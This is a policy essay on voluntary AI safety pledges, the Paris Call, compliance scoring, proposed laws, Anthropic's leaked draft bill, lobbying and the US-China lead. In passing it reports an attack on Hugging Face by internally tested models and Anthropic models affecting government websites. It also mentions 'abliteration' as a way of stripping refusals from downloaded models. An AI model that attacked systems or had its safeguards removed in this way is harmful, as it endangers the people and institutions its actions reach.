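The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs. Ferguson also runs the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. In September he was openly suspicious of companies that wanted an antitrust exemption, but this time he was present when six of them accepted common dates. This suggests that the administration objects much more to joint limits on development than to joint timetables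 for audits.

The meeting was also useful to the White House, which reported that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat. Whether or not that assessment is right, governments like to have industry support for such reassurances.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six weeks after the Accord, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a longer and more international text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early press reports counted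 six countries and ten companies.

The Paris text starts from the same premise as Amodei, that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks". Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering deliberate misuse, growing autonomy and loss of human control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would make different companies' results easier to compare.

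In Paris, developers promised to put in place fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The Accord has no equivalent promise. Covering internal use matters because the attack on Hugging Face, itself a signatory, came from models being tested internally. The promise covers only models "within their control", and a company cannot shut down copies that people have downloaded. Several signatories release downloadable models. They acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", a method of editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promised nothing specific about it.

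The promises on outside evaluation are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but this should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so they have not promised to change those practices. Elsewhere the signatories commit to independent evaluation and to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognized by national authorities, which leaves them nothing to comply with where no such standards exist.

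The signatories recognized the value of companies and governments sharing timely information with one another about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, but again they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The governments promised whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation, and accepted that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. The commitments on whistleblowers and liability are useful if parliaments act on them.

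CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the other three agreements. A weakness more specific to the Paris Call is its list of signatories.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
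| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four texts. Google and Meta accepted every text until the one that treated AI risk as a shared problem, which the US government also stayed out of. A single absence is weak evidence, because companies skip meetings for many reasons and Google had endorsed plenty of shared work before. But the American texts of 2023 and 2026 each had the president's personal backing, and a US company risked much less by ignoring Paris than by refusing a lunch at the White House.

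### How the earlier promises fared

In 2023, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54%, so even they disclosed only around half of what the rubric covered. This is worrying because stolen weights would undo most other precautions, such as the owner's safety filters, which a thief would not run.

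A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their most valuable property. The promises also covered only models near the frontier, which some of the 16 companies, such as Salesforce and Palantir, were not training. The study measures how well outsiders could check the promises, and the results were very poor, but it is a less reliable measure of how many companies kept them.

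The Seoul commitment is easier to check because it had a specific deadline: companies were to publish a framework by February 2025. The nine frameworks that followed the summit are probably the best result of any of these agreements, even though six signatories had not produced one in time for METR's list. Musk's xAI produced an eight-page draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models. The company promised a final version within three months but didn't publish it until August.

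The companies were worse at keeping the harder part of the Seoul promise, which was not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. A third of the frameworks in METR's December 2025 review had no conditions for halting development. Anthropic now commits to "strongly consider" a pause when a careless rival is close, which is also hard to reconcile with what it signed at Seoul. The Seoul text gave governments no way to enforce the company's commitment.

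Some disputes about compliance could never be settled because the promises were too vague. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The signatories had promised openness without setting a deadline, so both positions were defensible. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The 2023 promise to report on models covered only significant new releases, and OpenAI itself judged which releases were significant.

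Broader indexes rate companies on their safety practices in general, including practices they never promised to adopt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized the 2023 call for a pause, publishes one, the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range.

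The lowest marks were for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that is much more capable than people. No company got more than a D. The experts complained that the companies expected to build such AI soon but had published no convincing plan for controlling it. That is difficult to dispute, even though the institute has campaigned against racing to build these systems and another grader might have been more lenient about plans for a technology that did not exist yet.

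All these exercises give companies credit for what they publish. A company that writes a thorough policy and ignores it will outscore one that takes the precautions the policy describes but publishes little. Embedded evaluators could correct some of this by comparing the policy with what staff do. Scores also cannot show whether a promise changed anything, since a company could get full marks on the 2023 rubric without changing any practice after signing. Finding out would require comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and there are hardly any because nearly every large US developer signed.

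So far, companies have tended to keep promises to produce something visible by a certain date, but have been less reliable with expensive or secret promises. Most of the six will therefore probably have an auditor, a team and a roadmap by 31 December or soon after. The quality of these is likely to vary as much as that of the frameworks did.

### When a promise becomes law

The most common criticism of such agreements is that companies commit only to what they already do, and there is a lot of truth in it. The leading laboratories were testing their models for dangerous capabilities before July 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks before Seoul, and Anthropic had offered evaluators permanent access before the Accord. The Paris signatories wrote "existing practices" into the text.

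Defenders can reply that recording existing practice is useful because it gives legislators a baseline. Once every leading company has accepted outside audits, none can easily tell Congress that they are impossible. A law can then extend the practice to companies that never agreed to it and stop those that did from backing out. This has happened several times, with mixed results.

In October 2023, three months after the first commitments, President Biden signed an executive order that made parts of two of them compulsory. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the government on their safety tests and on how they protected their weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. This ended the requirements after less than 15 months but left the voluntary commitments in place.

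California's SB 53, from September 2025, has proved more durable. The legislature noted in the act that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was inconsistent. Large developers now have to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These requirements are almost the same as the Seoul commitments, except that breaking them carries a penalty. The penalty is small for companies of this size (Anthropic raised 65,000 times as much in one funding round), and a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and explains why. But the law also covers large developers that did not attend the Seoul summit.

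A company that signs a voluntary pledge may still refuse to sign a similar document tied to law. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice that sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under its AI Act. The code covers much of the same ground as the Seoul commitments. Meta had signed the commitments but refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty. The act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code, and this is the main advantage of a statute over a pledge.

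Voluntary agreements can also make a law less likely, by letting a government say that it has dealt with the problem. Basu described the Accord as formalizing self-regulation as Washington's response to the summer's safety failures. The text leaves room for its measures to become law one day, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. But Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. If Congress copied the Accord into law, it would need to replace the test of whether controls work "as intended" with some external standard. Otherwise companies could avoid fines by lowering their own goals.

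### The Manchester Compact

Britain plans to make the next attempt. On the day of the Paris meeting, *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international norms for AI to the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

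These commitments overlap heavily with the Paris Call, so the main difference would be the membership. The G20 includes the United States, which did not sign in Paris, and China, which makes agreement harder to reach. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can insist on softening a clause it dislikes, and the American government has so far preferred to let companies make their own arrangements.

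Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for twenty governments to agree could delay a British bill for a long time. California turned the Seoul promise into law without waiting for an international agreement on enforcement.

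## Lobbying for binding law and the charge of self-interest

A legislature can force a company's rivals to keep a promise, which the company itself cannot do. In the worked game's prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 5 by racing while the others pace and 4 by pacing with them. Suppose a law imposes a two-point fine on any company that races. Racing then earns 3 if the others pace and 0 if they race, while pacing earns 4 and 0, so a company never does worse by pacing. If the authorities catch only half of all violators, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

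A company that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken therefore has a selfish reason to support a law that restricts it. It would also need no antitrust exemption to obey that law. Amodei gave a similar reason in November for distrusting self-regulation. He wrote that even if most companies behave well, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

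### What Amodei asked for in June and November

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make companies publish their safety procedures and report incidents. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that this had been right while the risks were too vague to target, but that it was now time for binding rules. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires aircraft to pass technical tests before they carry passengers and can ground them afterwards. He wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful AI models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed.

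The framework that Amodei's company published with the essay would tie civil penalties to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeat offences. If the penalty were 1% of revenue, a company with $50 billion in annual sales would owe $500 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Companies would also have to publish a risk report every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

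The power to block a model's release matters more than a requirement to test the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a framework from the same month that required a federal evaluator to examine each model before release but did not let the evaluator block the release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

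By the end of November Amodei wanted considerably more. His outline of a law has five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or outside organizations that they license test frontier models. The government can block internal training and use as well as commercial release.
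3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The extension to internal use is the most important change from June, because a law that covered only releases would not have applied to the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

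### Where the other companies stand

On the day Amodei published these principles, OpenAI's leaders proposed their limits on superintelligence. Both companies want a developer to demonstrate its safeguards before it goes further, but one proposed a ceiling on how capable models may be and the other a limit on how fast they may improve. The ceiling would let slower companies catch up with the leader, while the limit on speed would tend to keep the leader in front. The company that proposed the limit on speed had the stronger claim to the lead in September, though this may be a coincidence.

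OpenAI's legislative plans are less definite than Anthropic's. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, called OpenAI's plans vague and said the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. OpenAI replied that it had engaged with both parties and with statehouses across the country.

Google has been more cautious. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's principle that people must always control AI and looked forward to helping governments "get this balance right". He supported the aim of a law but did not back any particular one. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told VandeHei and Allen there was "no path forward without regulation".

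Meta disagrees with the premise, since Zuckerberg believes each company already has enough reason to be careful. SpaceX's position is less clear. Musk supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed in 2024. But his AI company sued California at the end of 2025 over a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on, and his three-word endorsement of Amodei in September did not mention legislation.

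### What happened in Congress

By early December, Congress had passed none of this, nor had it passed Sanders's bill to outlaw the most advanced AI. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement".

The most developed alternative is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require licensed outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. In exchange, it would preempt, or override, state laws on frontier AI.

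Democrats take control of both chambers in January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

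Anthropic has had more success in the states. It supported the laws that California, New York and Illinois passed. Amodei said in a post on 7 December that the company had played a key part in the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country, and had also pushed for bills stronger than California's in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published the full post in Chinese.

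### The case for regulatory capture

If complying with a safety law costs every company $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in sales spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a challenger with $500 million spends 10%. The larger company can support the law sincerely and still gain from it, because the law burdens the challenger a hundred times more relative to revenue.

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, made this argument against the November proposals. He wrote that they impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The same companies also help write the rules, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. They can define the tests around what they already do. An evaluator that depends on them for access, and perhaps for fees,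 has reason to stay on good terms with them.

Warnings of danger can also help the company that issues them. When Anthropic argues for regulation by pointing out that its model found serious flaws in every major operating system, customers and investors also learn how good the model is. Altman called this fear-based marketing in April, though he has issued similar warnings himself. A chief executive who says that only careful companies should build such a technology is also arguing for limits on who can compete.

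In September, Sacks proposed a test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sincerity. He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He also told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Sanders made a similar demand from the left in August, when he told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause and quoted their safety pledges, according to *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026).

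The challenge is fair for any measure that a company can afford alone. It works badly for a joint slowdown, which would expose the companies to antitrust suits. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slowed down alone achieved only about a quarter of what all three could together. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The threat of damages therefore does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

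Sacks is less opposed to regulation than his posts suggest. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, summarized in 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he supported transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were independent. He had earlier questioned METR's independence. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR gives that doubt some basis, although Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

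### Who would be covered, and who would pay

Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals would meet neither financial condition. Sacks's complaint about small custom models is therefore wrong about this framework, at least on direct costs.

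His argument is stronger for a company just above the line, which would face the same fixed costs as its much larger rivals. Start-ups could also suffer indirectly if the government blocked a large open-weight model that they build on. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that some online critics accused Amodei of wanting strict rules to suppress open models that threaten Anthropic's business. Legislators could reduce the burden of fixed costs by scaling fees and duties with revenue, as the framework already does with penalties. The indirect harm to start-ups is harder to address, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

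Exempting small companies also carries safety risks. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

Whoever pays the evaluators may influence what they find. In June, Anthropic proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to the companies they examine, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators stop companies from choosing the most lenient. This would reduce Anthropic's control over its own audits, but in the autumn its lobbyists circulated a different proposal.

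### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

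The figure of 50 casualties attracted a lot of anger, some of it unfair, since California's law uses the same figure. But California uses it to define which risks a company must plan for and report, while the draft made it the threshold for any government action.

The rest of the draft departed further from what Anthropic had said in public.

| | June framework | Leaked draft | Amodei in November and December |
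|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent, held to common standards and assigned to companies | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; companies may pay them | Government agencies, or organizations that they license |
| Blocking a model | Government power, with safeguards against misuse | Only if a federal court agrees | Government power, through a defined process that might include the courts |
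| State laws | Congress may override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | Federal law is mainly a minimum that states may exceed |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from releasing it. The department could never set standards for evaluators. The draft would also have overridden the Californian, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, and barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

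Hashim credits the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security and on models that escape containment. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws. But the company modelled its June proposal on the aviation regulator, which can ground an aircraft first and defend the decision in court later, so it is hard to see why the company would then require a court order to stop a dangerous model.

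Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft left out newer ideas such as pacing because Anthropic was still working out how to turn them into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a bill a company circulates shows legislators what it would settle for, so a weak one lowers expectations even if the company would like more.

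### Amodei's reply

The argument resumed in December when Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that people now had to judge them by their actions. Amodei replied in a post on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked to see the June framework in legislative language, and that he had told his team to go ahead. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a complete bill, and it was too broad on preemption. He said he had not read it himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For SB 1047, by contrast, he said he had spent hours a day on the text for several weeks, drafted alternative versions and called the governor.

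This account fits badly with what an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico in October, that the bill represented the company's framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei also maintains that Anthropic has advocated the same things everywhere, but the draft's rules on evaluators contradict the June framework on one point, and he did not list that point among the mistakes.

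He defended the role of the courts on the merits. He argued that an agency that can block anything without giving reasons may become careless and approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is a plausible reply to critics who assume that broader powers always make a law stricter, but it does not justify having the judge ignore the agency's expertise or weigh harm on only one side.

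The draft is good evidence that Anthropic lobbied for weaker rules than its speeches called for in the autumn of 2026. It is poorer evidence that the company planned to shut out competitors. A company trying to do that would want strict licensing and expensive audits, but this draft would have made audits cheap. It mainly protected developers, including Anthropic's rivals, from the government.

### Political spending

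Companies also lobby by funding election campaigns. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light federal rules over separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of the group's first targets was Bores. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state elections and had reportedly set aside $65 million by then.

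Anthropic's money has therefore gone to the side it supports in public. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals, and in his December post he described this spending as a way to counter Leading the Future. Meta's spending is also consistent with Zuckerberg's views. There is a mismatch at OpenAI, where Brockman signed the November proposal to limit superintelligence but had helped to start the best-funded campaign against the kind of state laws that already bind frontier companies. He could consistently hold both positions if he wants one national rule instead of fifty state rules, though Leading the Future's opponents doubt that it would accept a strict national rule.

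These donations make it easier to suspect regulatory capture whichever side a company takes, because a company that funds its regulators' campaigns has an interest in the result even if it is asking for stricter rules. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, told Curi that his party should make the industry's political money an issue.

### How Anthropic lost favour with the government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a company facing consequences for the conditions it set. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

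The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October the company sought a rehearing, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

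The majority's reasoning is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to control their models carefully. A developer that can change its model's behavior after delivery can fix a dangerous fault, but it can also refuse a customer's orders, and the Pentagon objected to that ability to refuse.

Four days after losing the appeal, Amodei signed the Accord at the White House. One part of the government was welcoming Anthropic while another considered it a security risk. The welcome did not last long. Officials told Curi that Amodei had said nothing at that meeting about incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. The company told the government about the incidents on 8 October and the public a day later. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. Curi also reported that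 the Federal Trade Commission was developing an investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei attributes part of the government's hostility to Anthropic's campaign for regulation. Hashim thinks this hostility explains the leaked draft, since a capricious administration had targeted the company that wrote it. This explanation is more convincing than the profit motive alone. A company that has just lost to the Pentagon in court has good reason to want a judge to review what a hostile official decides about its next model. But it would then be using its own dispute to shape a law that applies to everyone, which is also a form of capture.

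### Investors and the planned share sale

Any promise to slow down also has to be acceptable to the people who finance the company. Suppose a company has sales at an annual rate of $50 billion, doubling every year. It would sell about $72 billion over the next year, or about $67 billion if a delayed model stopped its growth for six weeks. The estimated $5 billion loss is probably too high, since the company could keep improving its existing models, but it doesn't account for customers who switch permanently to a rival.

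Anthropic has made some sacrifices of this kind. It has postponed its next model, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic thinks it can restrain itself while its rivals are free to continue. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Its legal form helps, because the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns, though the law does not oblige them to choose safety.

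Curi reports that regulators wonder whether Anthropic and OpenAI publish bad news on Friday nights to protect their planned stock market listings, or whether their teams are just inexperienced in Washington. But VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

Listing on a stock exchange could make some of a company's promises harder to break, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about its plans. Lawyers will therefore tend to make any promise in a prospectus vague. They will also want it to warn that safety measures may reduce revenue, which gives investors weaker grounds for complaint when the company slows down. Delaying a release will be harder when a quarter's results are poor and a finished model has yet to undergo its safety tests.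 If a statute required those tests, the directors could tell shareholders that they had no choice.

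## Bringing in China

A US law cannot stop a company in Beijing or Hangzhou from training a model, so Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his September warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead if democracies slow down more than that.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its old pace, while the follower continues at that old pace. The gap shrinks by 1 − f months every month, so the follower catches up after L/(1 − f) months.

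| Lead | Leader slows to 80% | Leader halves its pace | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months |

In 30 months at 80% of its old pace, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress, so it gains only six months, which is exactly its lead. However it spreads the slowdown, the leader can't delay by more than its lead, L, in total without falling behind.

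Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but most estimates of the US lead over China are shorter than that. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Amodei said in November that the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. If Raschka is right, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up almost half the lead once every US company joined in.

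These estimates compare released models. American companies have stronger models in-house, and Chinese companies may too, so nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their best models are.

Bauschard asks what the lead is in. China might have AI working in more factories and vehicles while the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem, and a small advantage on benchmarks does not by itself give a country drones. He agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. If it would do little harm for China to catch up, democracies could reasonably slow down by more than L.

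### When the follower learns from the leader

The formula assumes that the follower moves at the same speed whatever the leader does, which is doubtful because Chinese companies learn from American models. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

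If a share d of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work and slows down with it, the gap shrinks by only (1 − d)(1 − f) months every month. If d is a half, a leader that is three months ahead and halves its pace keeps its lead for 12 months instead of six, and the delay it can accept before losing that lead doubles to six months. An American slowdown therefore gains more time the more heavily Chinese companies depend on American models. But a thief who copies the best model's weights reduces L to zero immediately.

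In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues for measuring the US lead over China in computing power rather than in months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if a single Chinese project had all the country's chips and four US companies shared the American total equally, each company would still have 2.25 times as much computing power as the Chinese project.

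In the formula, Parrack's follower moves at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the leader's old pace, so a leader that slowed to that pace could keep its lead indefinitely. But if Chinese research is that slow, the gap should have widened by now. It is still a few months, which suggests that Chinese labs make up much of the difference by copying. Parrack accepts that distillation or theft could erase the lead, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

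*America First* (2026) asks whether the United States could set the pace alone, since coordination is necessary only if China might otherwise overtake it. At the other extreme, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy's title fairly describes a slowdown that lasts longer than the US lead. A shorter one would use up part of the lead, but three months is much less time than Amodei wanted for safety research. Gaining a year or more would require a longer lead, strong evidence for Parrack's argument, or China's agreement.

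### What China might agree to

The easiest of the three agreements on Amodei's list is a ban on narrow, dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He asked the UN Security Council to start with this ban when he spoke to it by video on 23 September. The meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

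Neither government would give up much by agreeing to keep AI from helping terrorists make pathogens, because a pathogen could reach both countries. The burden would fall mainly on companies that release downloadable models, since users can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. China's leading developers release many of their best models this way, so even the easiest agreement would burden them more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

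Shared testing before release would be harder, because the other side would learn what a model can do from a test of its hacking ability. A government may also want to use an ability that the testers consider dangerous.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest of all. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety, ABC News reported.

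His comparison with the Cold War missile treaties is helpful in one way, because a country does not need the most missiles to deter an attack and may not need the fastest possible AI research to defend itself. But the Soviet Union and the United States had arsenals of comparable size when they capped them, whereas a speed limit would preserve a gap. If both countries halve their pace while the United States is three months ahead, China stays as far behind in capability but now needs six months to reach the current American level. Chinese negotiators would presumably want something in return for accepting that delay.

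### What the companies have tried themselves

Staff of US companies have met Chinese experts privately since at least 2023. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions twice in Geneva the previous year. A private mediation group arranged the meetings, and officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about them. The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy ideas, some of which fed into discussions at the United Nations and the British AI summit of November 2023. They announced no agreement, and the large Chinese AI companies did not take part.

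Scientists have gone further in public. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior researchers such as Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of computer science's Turing Award. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Prominent Chinese scientists had therefore endorsed a limit close to the one Amodei wanted two and a half years later. No government has made the list binding. It is mainly useful as evidence that worry about losing control of AI doesn't come only from America.

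Company leaders have also made speeches and visits. Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing in June 2023 and asked Chinese researchers to help make advanced AI safe. Musk visited Beijing at about the same time. He said afterwards that he had discussed the risks with senior officials and that he understood China would introduce regulation. China had already published draft rules for generative AI in April, before his visit, and it issued the rules in July. In 2026 Amodei spoke at an AI summit in New Delhi and proposed a ban on AI-made biological weapons to the Security Council. Neither the United States nor China has announced the ban.

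The Chinese company Zhipu was among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul safety commitments, and two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. None of the three is among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR counted. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign, so the Seoul commitments do not cover most of the Chinese developers that matter now.

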